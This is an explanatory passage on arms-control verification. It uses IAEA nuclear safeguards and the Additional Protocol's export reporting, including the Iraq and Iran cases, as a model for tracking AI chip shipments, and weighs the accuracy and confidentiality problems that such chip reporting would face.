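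Small percentage errors also matter in nuclear safeguards. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as accounts. Chips, unlike plutonium in solution, can be counted exactly if inspectors can get into the building.

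For years the IAEA concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald take this as a warning against relying on inspections alone. The agency now uses a much wider range of information about each country, including trade.

One source of that information is the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it report their exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, stating what was shipped, how much, when, and where the buyer will use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm the delivery. This is in effect a mirror comparison of individual shipments, with details that ordinary trade statistics leave out.

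A similar report for AI chips would list the model, the serial numbers and the data centre. It would be harder to keep accurate than a report on nuclear equipment, which has few suppliers and buyers. Millions of AI chips pass through distributors who may not know the final address when they ship them. Companies would also want assurances of confidentiality, because the reports would reveal their customers and expansion plans.

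Ansari argues that governments should judge chip verification by the IAEA's standard, which requires that cheating leave signs inspectors are likely to find, not that cheating be impossible. Export reports can help inspectors find those signs even when the importing country stops cooperating. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but its suppliers could still report what they sold it. The IAEA could not learn from those reports how many centrifuges Iran was making itself.
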